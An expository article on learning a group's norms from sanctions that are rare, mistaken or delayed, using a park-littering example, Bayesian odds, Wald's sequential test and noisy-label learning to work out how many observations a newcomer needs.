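# Learning norms from sanctions when enforcement is rare, mistaken or late

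## The learning problem and the three faults of enforcement

Norm identification means watching a group to work out which rules it enforces. People do this whenever they start a job or move to another country. Nobody gives them a full list of the rules, so they watch what others do and who gets scolded. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in a small simulated community, gives the example of a new care-home worker who has to find out where to walk, when someone may change the television channel and how the residents queue for snacks.

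Software agents, programs that act on their own in an environment they share with others, have the same problem, because a designer cannot foresee every rule an agent will meet. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, lists several reasons why telling an agent the rules on arrival can fail. The communication channel may be too narrow, the group may never have put its norms into words, the two sides may lack a common vocabulary, the informant may be malicious, and the norms may change after the briefing. An agent that cannot rely on being told the norms has to learn them from what it observes, above all from punishments.

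People leave most violations unpunished, sometimes punish someone who did nothing wrong, and often punish late. How much can a newcomer still learn about the norms from these punishments?

### A newcomer in the park

*Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, gives a simple example. In a virtual park, represented as a grid, agents can move, eat and litter. Some drop their rubbish on the ground and others carry it to a bin. A few dislike littering and may shout at the litterer or shake their heads when they see it. A newcomer who doesn't know the park's rules watches what happens nearby and might record five events in this order: A eats, A litters, B moves, A moves, B shouts at A.

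The newcomer can tell that something has gone wrong, but not what A did wrong. (Savarimuthu and colleagues give their agent a built-in ability to recognise a reprimand, and they admit that recognising one is a difficult problem in itself.) Littering is the obvious answer only to someone who already knows about parks. A moved just before the shout and ate earlier, and either act might be the offence. The offence might also be eating and then littering, or failing to do something, such as greet B. To narrow down the possibilities, the newcomer counts which acts tend to come before sanctions, which requires more than one shout.

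A *norm* is a rule that a group backs with sanctions. A *prohibition* is a norm that forbids an act, such as littering, and an *obligation* is a norm that requires one, such as tipping the waiter. A *violation* is doing what a prohibition forbids or failing to do what an obligation requires. A *sanction* is an observable act of disapproval or punishment directed at someone, such as a fine, a shout or a shake of the head.

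### What a sanction adds, and what it leaves out

Suppose that every visitor walks around the fountain clockwise. The newcomer can see this pattern but cannot tell whether anyone would mind a visitor going the other way. It may be a habit, or a convention that people find handy. Researchers disagree about where conventions end and norms begin, but *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, a longer treatment of the park, counts a pattern as a norm if people are punished for departing from it. Savarimuthu and colleagues note that a convention may become a norm once people start to sanction those who ignore it.

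Sanctions also help distinguish what the group forbids from what is physically impossible. A park wall physically stops people from walking through it, so no norm is needed to explain why nobody does. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible that is backed by observable sanctions, not by physical constraints or the agent's own task. In their simulated community, agents can still make a forbidden move, but it has a consequence.

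Sanctions usually carry no label identifying the norm that was violated. Cranefield and colleagues point out that an observer can see one person shouting angrily at another and understand the displeasure without overhearing the conversation, or see a police officer writing an infringement notice and know there was a violation without knowing which. Their model therefore uses the same symbol for every sanction, whatever the offence. They say that labelled sanctions would speed up learning, but consider it unrealistic to assume them.

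The missing label is a bigger problem for obligations, because people are then sanctioned for something they did not do. A waiter who shouts at a departing customer may be reacting to the missing tip, but the newcomer's record shows only that the customer ordered, ate, paid and left. The newcomer would have to pick out the missing tip from all the things the customer did not do, which have no obvious limit.

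Some rules cannot be told apart even with perfect information. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a traveller going from a to d through either b or c. A prohibition on going to b after a has the same effect as an obligation to go to c after a, because every traveller behaves the same way under both and the same people are sanctioned. Observing that journey therefore cannot show which rule the group has in mind, but the difference does not matter to a newcomer who only wants to make the journey without being sanctioned.

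### Three faults

**Missed violations.** Visitors drop litter when nobody is looking, and people who do see it often keep quiet. Cranefield and colleagues use separate probabilities for somebody observing a violation and for the observer then sanctioning it. If someone sees a quarter of the littering in the park, and a third of those sightings lead to a shout, only about 8 per cent of the littering is sanctioned. Someone watching from a bench across the lawn can't tell whether a violation went unseen or the observer kept quiet, so it is convenient to combine the two probabilities into the *punishment rate*, r, the probability that a sanction follows a violation.

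A newcomer can also be misled when it sees no sanctions at all. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives two possible explanations. Either nobody in the park punishes anything, or everyone has accepted the norm and obeys it, so there is nothing to punish. An agent that wrongly assumes the first and drops the norm may discover its mistake when it is sanctioned.

**Mistaken sanctions.** The *false-sanction rate*, f, is the probability that a sanction follows an act that complied with the norm. B may have blamed the wrong visitor, hold a grudge, or be enforcing a private standard that nobody else shares. The last case is less clear-cut. Cranefield and colleagues treat punishment for personal reasons as noise, a small probability of a stray punishment after any step. In the park papers, by contrast, the punishers start with only their personal standards, and the group's norm grows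 out of their shouting. If one visitor reliably shouts at people who eat, a newcomer can't tell from the shouting alone whether it is noise around the real norms or weak enforcement of a new one, because that depends on whether anybody else cares.

**Delay** separates a sanction from the act it punishes. The standard example, again from *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, is a speeding ticket that arrives two days after the drive. By then the observer may have discarded the record of the drive, and an observer who still has it must search through two days of other acts. Delay can also look like the other two faults. If B shouts at A for littering an hour after the act, when A is sitting quietly on a bench, a newcomer who pairs each sanction with the latest act will record that the littering went unpunished and that A was punished for sitting.

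Researchers often leave out some of these faults to study something else. Cranefield and colleagues allow missed violations and stray punishments but assume that any sanction is immediate. Li and colleagues exclude all three faults. In their community, every violation, and nothing else, brings an immediate public mark on the violator. They leave noisy feedback to future work.

### A thousand visits

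A small table can show the first two faults. It uses r, f and the *violation share* v, the fraction of observed cases in which someone breaks the norm. Suppose there are 1,000 visits to the park, each with one opportunity to litter, and that v = 0.2, r = 0.1 and f = 0.02. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers.

| | Sanction | No sanction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor litters | 20 | 180 | 200 |
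| Visitor does not litter | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 visitors, 200 litter and 800 comply. One in ten of those who litter are shouted at (20 people), as are one in fifty of those who comply (16 people). So 16 of the 36 sanctions, or 44 per cent, fall on people who did nothing wrong.

The mistaken share is this high, even with a false-sanction rate of only 2 per cent, because compliant visitors outnumber litterers four to one. In general, mistaken sanctions make up (1 − v)f / [(1 − v)f + vr] of the total. If only 5 per cent of visitors littered, the same r and f would produce 5 deserved sanctions and 19 mistaken ones. With these values of r and f, mistaken sanctions outnumber deserved ones whenever v is below 1/6. Raising r to 0.5 at the original v would lower the mistaken share to 14 per cent.

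Not all of the 20 punished litterers were punished because of the norm. If litterers receive stray shouts as often as anyone else, about 4 of the 200 would have been shouted at even in a park where nobody minded litter. This is why the definition of r includes the words "for whatever reason".

A litterer is still five times as likely to be shouted at as a visitor who does not litter (10 per cent against 2), and a newcomer has to learn from that ratio. The absence of a shout is much less informative, because 18.7 per cent of the visitors who are not shouted at had littered, against 20 per cent of all visitors.

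The calculations so far have sorted the visits by littering, but the newcomer does not know that littering is what matters. Suppose that half of the visitors eat, and that all the litter comes from people who have eaten. The same 1,000 visits then show 26 sanctions among 500 eaters and 10 among 500 non-eaters. Eating therefore looks like an offence too, because eaters are sanctioned 2.6 times as often. The newcomer can correct this mistake by looking at the 300 visitors who ate and used the bin. They received 6 sanctions, a rate of 2 per cent, which is the same as for people who ate nothing. But a newcomer needs many visits to distinguish reliably between rates of 2 per cent and 5 per cent, and cannot do so by watching only the sanctions and ignoring the eaters who were not sanctioned.

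### Whether a norm exists and whether obeying it pays

A visitor could reasonably conclude from the table that littering is fairly safe, but that is a different question from whether there is a norm against it. Suppose the walk to the bin takes 1 unit of effort and a shout is as bad as 5 units of effort. Littering raises the chance of a shout from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, so it adds 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 units of expected harm and saves 1 unit of effort. The visitor is better off littering, even though there is a norm against it.

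Savarimuthu and colleagues separate the two questions in their agent's design. One component infers what the norm is, and another, the norm assessor, weighs it against the agent's personal standards and decides whether to follow it. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* also does not cover the decision to comply, and suggests that an agent could report a norm's *strength*, or how often violations are punished, separately from the norm itself. It also criticises older models in which agents learn whichever strategy brings them the most reward and the researchers then call that strategy the norm. Such agents have no notion of what others expect of them, so the models include neither violation nor enforcement.

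A failure to learn a norm is easy to confuse with a decision to break it, because a low punishment rate r makes the norm harder to detect and also lowers the expected penalty for breaking it. An experimenter who sees an agent littering in a park where enforcement is rare cannot tell from the littering alone whether the agent missed the norm or learned it and judged the risk acceptable. One way to separate these explanations is to tell an agent the rule and measure how well it then complies. Li and colleagues include a comparison of this kind.

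### Scoring a learner

Two measures from information retrieval describe how well a learner has done. *Precision* is the share of the norms it believes in that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real norms that it has found. Suppose the park has three norms, against littering, cycling and feeding the ducks, and the newcomer believes in four, against littering, cycling, eating and sitting on the grass. Two of its four beliefs are right, so precision is 50 per cent. It has found two of the three real norms, so recall is 67 per cent. A newcomer that demands less evidence will usually pick up more of the real norms but also more imaginary ones.

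Scoring the list of rules has a drawback because different rules can overlap or be equivalent. A ban on walking on the grass already covers a ban on walking on the grass after passing the fountain. If the group has only the first rule in mind, a learner that accepts both would lose marks even though the second does not change its behaviour. Cranefield and colleagues therefore score conduct. They define precision as the share of the learner's own plans that comply with the true norms, and recall as the share of the truly permitted plans that the learner is prepared to carry out.

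The newcomer who wrongly decides that the park forbids eating never litters, because all the litter comes from eaters, so its precision on the littering norm is 100 per cent. But 300 of the 800 compliant visits in the table included a meal, and the newcomer rules all of those out, which reduces its recall to 62.5 per cent. An experimenter who counts only violations can therefore miss that a learner is over-cautious.

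Li and colleagues guard against the same thing in another way. Their agent succeeds only if it completes both of its errands without a violation, so standing still earns nothing, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. They also ask the agent to state the norm it believes in, and have a language model judge that statement separately, because a learner can behave well by copying its neighbours without knowing the rule. Copying is likely to fail when the surroundings change, so they repeat the test in a layout the agent has not seen.

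## How much a sanction proves when the error rates are known

Suppose the newcomer in the park suspects a norm against littering and knows the punishment rate r and the false-sanction rate f, but doesn't know whether the norm exists. This is the easiest version of the problem, since a real newcomer may have the rates wrong, and it has an exact solution.

### The evidence in one act

The newcomer watches a visitor drop a wrapper. If the norm holds, a shout follows with probability r. If nobody in the park minds litter, a stray shout still follows with probability f. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if the norm holds divided by its probability if the norm does not hold. This ratio is r/f for a shout and (1 − r)/(1 − f) for no shout.

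Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With the rates from the park, r = 0.1 and f = 0.02, a newcomer that starts at even odds moves to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, when it hears a shout. If it hears nothing, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.98, and its confidence falls from 50 per cent to 48.

A shout is strong evidence when f is small because a stray shout is then unlikely. If only one act in a thousand drew a stray shout, a single shout would multiply the odds by 100, even in a park where nine litterers in ten go unpunished. Silence is weak evidence when r is small because the newcomer should expect silence in either case. It is strong evidence only under strict enforcement. At r = 0.98 and f = 0.01, seeing one person litter without being shouted at cuts the odds by a factor of about 50.

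A visitor who uses the bin provides no evidence about whether the norm exists. Any shout at that visitor is a mistake either way, so its probability is f with or without the norm, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Such visits would help a newcomer estimate f, but this newcomer already knows it.

Multiplying gets clumsy over a long record, so it is easier to work with *log odds*, the logarithm of the odds. Each independent observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, then with natural logarithms a shout adds 2.30 and a silence subtracts 0.095, so it takes about 24 silences to cancel one shout. The order of events doesn't matter, so the newcomer only needs to count the litterers who got a shout and those who didn't.

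### When to stop watching

The newcomer also needs a rule for deciding when it has seen enough. The standard one is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). QuantEcon's teaching text *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts its origin. During the Second World War, statisticians compared two projectile designs by fixing the number of firings in advance, say at 1,000. Garret Schuyler, a US Navy captain, objected that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked on the problem without completely solving it, then took it to Wald, who developed the test in response.

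The newcomer applies the test after every observation, using the likelihood ratio of everything seen so far. They accept the norm when the ratio rises to an upper threshold, reject it when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise make another observation.

The thresholds depend on the error rates the newcomer will tolerate. Let α be the probability of accepting a norm that does not exist, and β the probability of rejecting one that does. Wald recommends an upper threshold of (1 − β)/α. To derive it, suppose the ratio equals exactly A whenever the newcomer accepts. The records that end in acceptance are then, taken together, A times as probable with the norm as without it. Their total probability is 1 − β with the norm and α without it, so A must equal (1 − β)/α. The same argument gives β/(1 − α) for the lower threshold.

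For errors of 1 per cent each way, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one is 1/99. A newcomer that starts from even odds therefore accepts the norm once the odds reach 99 to 1, a probability of 99 per cent.

Even odds are often too high a starting point, though. In a park where almost anything might be forbidden, perhaps one candidate rule in a hundred is real. A newcomer who starts from odds of 1 to 99 needs a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99 = 9,801 to reach the same 99% confidence. That is twice the distance in log odds, so it takes about twice as many observations.

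How long the climb takes depends on the average step. If the norm holds, a violation changes the log odds on average by

D = r ln(r/f) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − f)].

Statisticians call D the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The newcomer needs total evidence of ln 99, about 4.6, and each violation adds D on average, so the expected number of violations is roughly 4.6/D. (Allowing for the 1 per cent of cases in which the newcomer wrongly rejects the norm lowers this by about 2 per cent.) At r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, D is 0.144 and the expected number is 32. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives the same rule in general form, log(1/α) divided by the divergence. It also proves the identity behind the rule, that the expected evidence in the whole record equals the expected number of observations times the divergence per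 observation. The identity holds for any stopping rule whose expected running time is finite.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error probabilities. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, prove this again for a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. In that case, the test reduces to tossing until one side leads by a fixed number. They draw every possible stopping rule as a colouring of a grid of heads and tails, then turn an arbitrary rule into the fixed-lead rule through small changes, none of which increases the combined penalty for errors and tosses by more than a negligible amount. Wald's test is therefore a benchmark for any learner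 that has only sanctions from which to infer a norm. A learner with other evidence, such as visitors going out of their way to find a bin, may need fewer sanctions.

### What a calibrated learner has to see

A *calibrated learner* assumes the true punishment and false-sanction rates. The table applies the formula to such a learner, with f = 0.01, even starting odds and 1 per cent errors each way. The counts are approximate averages calculated for illustration, not results from the papers. The fifth column divides the number of violations by a violation share of v = 0.2, because the four acts in five that comply add no evidence. The last column gives the number of litterers the newcomer must watch to rule out a norm that doesn't exist.

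| r | A sanction multiplies the odds by | No sanction multiplies them by | Violations to accept a real norm | All acts observed, v = 0.2 | Acts of littering to rule out a norm that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98 | 0.02 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.51 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.81 | 11 | 55 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 32 | 160 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.96 | 111 | 555 | 186 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.99 | 1,170 | 5,850 | 1,470 |

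Under strict enforcement, one or two incidents are enough to tell whether the norm exists. The Bayesian learner of Cranefield and colleagues, which updates odds in this way, operates under the conditions in the top row, since their experimental settings imply r ≈ 0.98 and f = 0.01. At r = 0.1, the newcomer needs to see about 32 violations, about three of them followed by a shout. At r = 0.02, it needs to see more than a thousand, because half of the shouts at litterers would have come even without a norm.

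Ruling a norm out takes longer than confirming it in nearly every row, because the newcomer has to accumulate evidence from acts that go unpunished. At r = 0.1, even if no littering is punished, the newcomer has to see 49 instances before the odds that a norm forbids it fall to 1 to 99.

These figures can be checked against a table in the University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution*, which lists the average number of observations needed to tell one rate from another, with looser error limits of 5 and 10 per cent. When the higher rate is the true one, it takes 16 observations to tell 0.10 from 0.01, 58 to tell 0.05 from 0.01, and 607 to tell 0.02 from 0.01. The counts above are a little under twice as large, as expected with stricter error limits.

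Greater confidence requires fairly few extra observations, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds. Reducing the error rates from one in a hundred to one in a thousand raises every count by about half. Lowering the thresholds shortens the test but can make errors much more common. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, the test took 11.1 observations on average and had error rates of 3 and 7 per cent. With much looser thresholds, it took 2.2 observations but wrongly rejected the first hypothesis 15 per cent of the time and wrongly accepted it 41 per cent of the time.

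The formula assumes that the odds land exactly on the threshold, but in fact they jump and can overshoot it, which matters for the smaller counts. At r = 0.98, one shout brings the odds to 98 to 1, just short of the required 99 to 1, so a newcomer that applies the threshold strictly has to wait for another. At r = 0.5, two shouts are usually enough, but the average wait is a little over four violations, not three. At r = 0.1, the true average is about 38. The extra wait leaves the newcomer more certain than the threshold requires. When QuantEcon ran the test on two easily distinguished hypotheses with target error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the actual rates were 1.2 and 2.2 per cent.

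Fischer and Ramdas (2024) study these jumps in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. They note that Wald's thresholds do not strictly guarantee either error rate, only that the two add up to at most α + β. For target error rates of 1 per cent the difference is trivial, since neither rate can exceed 1.02 per cent, and thresholds of 100 and 1/100 keep both within 1 per cent. They also describe a one-sided test that accepts the norm at a ratio of 1/α and never accepts its absence. If there is no norm, the probability that this test ever accepts one is at most α, however long it runs. This version may suit a newcomer who means to stay in the park and has no need to settle the question.

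All of these counts compare one candidate norm with no norm. The newcomer may also have to choose between two candidates, such as the norm against littering and the spurious norm against eating. Only visitors who eat and then use the bin help the newcomer decide, because they should be shouted at at rate r if the norm is against eating and at rate f if it is against littering. With the park's rates of r = 0.1 and f = 0.02, the newcomer needs to see about 90 such visitors.

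### How the cost grows, and where it becomes infinite

Mistaken sanctions can slow a newcomer's learning as much as missing ones. At r = 0.1, raising f from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the required number of violations from 32 to about 220. The group would have to double its punishment rate, to 0.2, to bring the number back to about 33. A group that wants newcomers to learn its norms may therefore gain as much from punishing fewer innocent people as from catching more guilty ones.

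When mistakes are very rare, the number of observations a newcomer needs grows roughly with 1/r, so halving enforcement roughly doubles it. If only one act in a million draws a stray shout, one shout at a litterer is conclusive. The newcomer then only has to wait for the first shout, which comes after 1/r violations on average: 10 at r = 0.1, 20 at r = 0.05 and 50 at r = 0.02. In the table, where f is 0.01, the number needed grows faster, from 11 to 32 to 111 as r halves from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, because each halving makes shouts rarer and also makes each shout less convincing.

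When r is close to f, the number of violations the newcomer must see is roughly proportional to f/(r − f)². Among n litterers, the newcomer expects about nf stray shouts, give or take the square root of nf. A real norm adds about n(r − f) more, which the newcomer can detect once it is a few times larger than the chance variation. Solving for n gives the formula above. For small f and a 1 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion, the constant is about 9. With f = 0.01, a punishment rate of 0.012 requires about 24,000 violations and a rate of 0.011 about 94,000, so halving the gap between r and f nearly quadruples the number required.

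A learner that knows the rates can therefore work out the norm whenever r is greater than f, however slightly, if it watches for long enough. At r = f both likelihood ratios equal 1, so the odds never move and nobody can learn anything from the sanctions. If stray shouts fall on litterers as often as on anyone else, r = f means that the group adds no punishment for littering. The group may still disapprove of litter, but a newcomer could not learn that by watching who gets shouted at.

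The practical limit comes much sooner. A newcomer who sees 20 visits a day would reach the 160 acts needed at r = 0.1 in just over a week, but the 5,850 needed at r = 0.02 would take most of a year.

### Sanctions that come in bursts

The counts assume that r and f stay fixed. They also assume that sanctions are independent, meaning that once we know whether the norm exists, a shout at one litterer makes a shout at the next no more or less likely. Neither assumption holds very well in parks, where a warden may be on duty only in the mornings and a visitor in a bad temper may shout at everyone nearby.

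If litterers come in groups of five, and a bystander either shouts at the whole group or ignores it, the five shouts count as one piece of evidence. The newcomer at r = 0.1 then needs to see 32 groups, or 160 violations. For weaker correlation, a rule of thumb from survey sampling is to multiply the number of violations needed under independence by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between any two sanctions within a group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the newcomer needs three times as many violations as if the sanctions were independent.

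A newcomer that overlooks the correlation between mistaken sanctions will overestimate its evidence and decide too early. In a park with no norm against litter, for example, 1 per cent of littering acts might draw a stray shout, as before, but always in runs of five. A newcomer that expects r = 0.1 and treats the shouts as independent multiplies its odds that a norm exists by 10 for each one, so the first run it meets raises them past 99 to 1. It has nearly a one in ten chance of meeting a run before it has seen enough silence to rule the norm out, although it planned for an error rate of one in a hundred.

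The newcomer can allow for correlation between shouts by asking how probable each shout was *given what had already happened*. If a bystander has just shouted at one litterer, the next litterer might have a 60 per cent chance of being shouted at if the norm exists and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't, so a second shout only doubles the odds that the norm exists. QuantEcon sets an exercise of this kind, in which each observation depends on the one before. Fischer and Ramdas show that the guarantee of their one-sided test does not need independence, provided the learner calculates each likelihood ratio in this conditional way. Correlation then makes the newcomer take longer to reach a conclusion but doesn't make it wrong more often.

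Uneven enforcement can help a newcomer that knows the pattern. Suppose half of the littering happens while the warden is on duty, when 19 per cent of it draws a shout, and half while she is away, when only the stray 1 per cent does. Overall r is still 0.1. A newcomer that ignores the warden's hours still needs 32 violations, but one that knows them, and gives no weight to what happens while she is away, needs only about 23 in all.

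## What goes wrong when the error rates are unknown or assumed wrongly

A newcomer rarely knows how strictly a group enforces its norms, and may assume the wrong rate. Suppose someone comes to the park, where 10 per cent of litterers get shouted at, from a town where 98 per cent do. They see ten people litter and hear one shout. If they still expect the town's rate, the shout multiplies their odds that a norm exists by 98, but each of the nine silences divides the odds by about 50. Starting from even odds, they end up giving the park about 1 chance in 18 trillion of having a norm against litter. Someone who expected a rate of 10 per cent would reach odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the norm from the same ten acts.

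### The cut-off

Call the rates that the newcomer assumes R and F, and suppose they never revise them. If an act really draws sanctions at a rate q, each instance of it changes the newcomer's log odds on average by

q ln(R/F) − (1 − q) ln[(1 − F)/(1 − R)].

Setting this to zero gives the sanction rate at which the evidence balances:

c = ln[(1 − F)/(1 − R)] / {ln(R/F) + ln[(1 − F)/(1 − R)]}.

Above c, evidence for a norm accumulates. Below c, evidence against it accumulates, so a newcomer who watches for longer only becomes surer that a real norm does not exist. With F = 0.01, c is about 0.46 for R = 0.98, 0.15 for R = 0.5 and 0.04 for R = 0.1. (These figures and the other park calculations below are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

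*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that when none of a learner's hypotheses is true, belief concentrates on the one nearest the truth, as measured by relative entropy. The cut-off c is a simple case of this result. The newcomer has only two hypotheses, that littering draws shouts at rate R or at rate F, and c is the rate equally far from both.

A newcomer who expects lax enforcement detects weakly enforced norms, but also sees norms where there are none. The table shows the long-run result of each assumption when F = 0.01.

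| Assumed R | Cut-off c | Norm enforced 30% of the time | Norm enforced 10% of the time | Permitted act that draws shouts 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.46 | missed | missed | correctly cleared |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | found | missed | correctly cleared |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | found | found | mistaken for a violation |

A permitted act can easily draw shouts 5 per cent of the time. In the park, 5.2 per cent of eaters were shouted at, because everyone who littered had also eaten. A newcomer who considers eating on its own and assumes R = 0.1 and F = 0.01 would accept a ban on eating after watching about 160 eaters. Correcting F to the park's true value of 0.02 raises the cut-off, the rate of shouts above which the evidence favours a ban, to only 5.0 per cent. The newcomer would therefore still accept the ban, though much more slowly.

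Close to the cut-off, the outcome depends heavily on luck. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a learner who believes a success rate must be either 0.2 or 0.8. If the true rate is 0.5, the two hypotheses are equally good, but the learner still has a real chance of becoming almost certain of one of them. If the true rate is 0.6, the learner eventually settles on 0.8, but needs considerably more data than if 0.8 were correct.

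Stopping early makes this worse. Suppose newcomers assume R = 0.98 in a park where r = 0.5, which is above the cut-off, and decide as soon as the odds pass 99 to 1 either way. Two silences at the start are enough for them to reject the norm. About four in ten would reject it, although they planned for an error rate of one in a hundred.

A newcomer who doesn't know the error rates can still reach the right answer eventually by assuming a punishment rate R no higher than the true rate r, and a false-sanction rate F no lower than the true rate f. This works as long as R is greater than F, because the cut-off always lies between them. If r is 0.5 and the newcomer assumes 0.1, confirming a norm takes about 4 violations instead of 3, and ruling out a norm that doesn't exist takes 64 instead of 7. The newcomer therefore needs only bounds that separate r from f, but when enforcement is rare, r and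 f may be so close that even these bounds are hard to find.

### Sanctions as noisy labels

Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem *noisy labels*. Each visit to the park is an example, and its label records whether somebody shouted. The label is wrong when nobody shouts at a violation or somebody shouts during a compliant visit. The learner has to recover the rule behind the correct labels.

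In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) describe a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed a stash or caught an innocent traveller. They assume that each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others, and that η is below one half, because at one half the labels would be random.

Their learner has a list of N candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees with a fraction η of them. A rule that misclassifies a fraction d of cases disagrees with η + d(1 − 2η), which is always more. The noise shrinks the gap between good and bad rules by a factor of 1 − 2η, and the learner needs enough examples to see the gap despite chance variation. To get a rule with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

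m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

examples. (If the learner knows only an upper bound on η, the bound goes into the formula instead.)

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 1.6 at η = 0.1, 25 at η = 0.4 and 100 at η = 0.45. With 100 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,100, 50,000 and 198,000 examples. Angluin and Laird quote a separate bound for labels without errors, which gives 93. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, and Laird had already calculated a tighter bound in 1987. The number of candidate rules matters much less than the noise because it enters only through its logarithm. Going from 100 rules to 10,000 increases the number of examples by about half.

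This model fits the park badly, because it assumes that violations go unpunished at the same rate as compliant visits are punished. An η of 0.1 means r = 0.9 and f = 0.1. In the park, 90 per cent of violations carry the wrong label, but only 2 per cent of compliant visits do. In the thousand visits of the earlier table, a ban on littering disagrees with the labels of 180 unpunished litterers and 16 innocent people who were shouted at, 196 in total. The rule that nothing is forbidden disagrees with only the 36 shouts, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements wrongly selects it over the ban.

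*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows the two kinds of error to have different rates, but requires the rates to add up to less than 1. In the park, the error rate is 1 − r for violations and f for compliant visits, so the condition becomes r > f. The same limit applies to a learner who knows both rates.

A learner that treats the labels as correct flags a kind of act as a violation only if more than half of its instances draw a sanction, which never happens when r is below one half. The threshold should instead be (r + f)/2, which is 6 per cent in the park. Littering is sanctioned 10 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold, and eating 5.2 per cent of the time, which is below it.

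The learner can get the same effect by weighting its disagreements. In the park, it should give a weight of 0.94 to each shout it fails to predict and 0.06 to each predicted shout that never comes. Over the thousand visits, the weighted total is then 25.8 for a ban on littering, 33.8 for no norm and 37.8 for a ban on eating. The learner therefore chooses the correct rule, the ban on littering, but it could set these weights only because it knew r and f, or at least their average.

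Natarajan and colleagues tested how much wrong noise rates matter by giving their algorithms rates that were off by up to 0.4 on six standard datasets. Accuracy usually stayed close to what the true rates gave, and they call the methods fairly robust. This is consistent with the cut-off, because a wrong rate changes the verdict only on cases that fall between the right threshold and the wrong one. In the park, any threshold between 5.2 and 10 per cent separates littering from eating, but with a threshold of 15 per cent the learner misses littering altogether.

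Their experiments also used error rates well below those that rare enforcement would produce. They flipped at most 40 per cent of the labels in each class, and some results were already poor at that level. On the Heart dataset, one of their two methods was 83 per cent accurate with a fifth of the labels flipped but only 57 per cent accurate with two fifths flipped, barely better than the 56 per cent from always guessing the more common class.

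### Unpunished violations as missing labels

If stray shouts are rare enough to ignore, a shout proves that the visitor broke a norm, but silence doesn't show whether they did. This is a case of *positive-unlabelled learning*, where the learner has some confirmed positive cases and many others that could be positive or negative. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives the example of a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Some proteins missing from the database also belong in it, and nobody keeps a list of those that don't.

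Elkan and Noto say no progress is possible without an assumption about which positive cases get a label. They assume labelled cases are *selected completely at random* from the positive ones. In the park, this means every violation has the same probability r of drawing a shout, wherever it happens and whoever commits it. The probability that a visit of a given kind draws a shout is then r times the probability that it is a violation. The newcomer can use an ordinary statistical model to predict the probability of a shout, then divide it by r to get the probability of a violation.

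The same assumption lets the newcomer estimate r. The newcomer fits the model to part of the record, applies it to the punished visits in the rest, and averages its predictions. Since every punished visit was a violation, the model should predict a shout for it with probability r. In a park with 200 litterers, 20 shouts and no stray ones, the model gives each litterer a 0.1 probability of a shout and everyone else zero, so the average over the 20 punished visitors is 0.1, the true rate. Elkan and Noto simulated 500 positive and 1,000 negative cases with a true labelling rate of 0.2, and their estimate from only 20 labelled cases was 0.1928.

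The method also requires the description of each visit to be detailed enough to settle whether it was a violation, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose the newcomer records only whether each visitor ate. The 20 shouts are then spread over 500 eaters, so the model estimates r as 0.04. The newcomer concludes that all 500 eaters broke a weakly enforced norm, when 200 litterers broke a norm enforced more than twice as often.

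*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) ranks the assumptions that make it possible to estimate r. The strongest is that positive and negative cases never look alike. A weaker one is that there is an *anchor set*, a recognisable kind of case that is always positive. In the park, emptying a whole bag of rubbish onto the grass might be such a case. The share of those acts that draw a shout would then give r, even if other cases were ambiguous.

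### A weakly enforced norm or a narrow one

Suppose again that 20 of 200 litterers get a shout and there are no stray shouts. The park might forbid all littering and punish a tenth of it, or it might forbid littering only by the fountain, where a tenth of the littering happens, and punish it every time. Both explanations predict 20 shouts, so the count determines only the product of the share of littering that is forbidden and the share of forbidden littering that is punished. Bekker and Davis make the general point that a missing label can mean either that few cases are positive or that few positive cases get labels.

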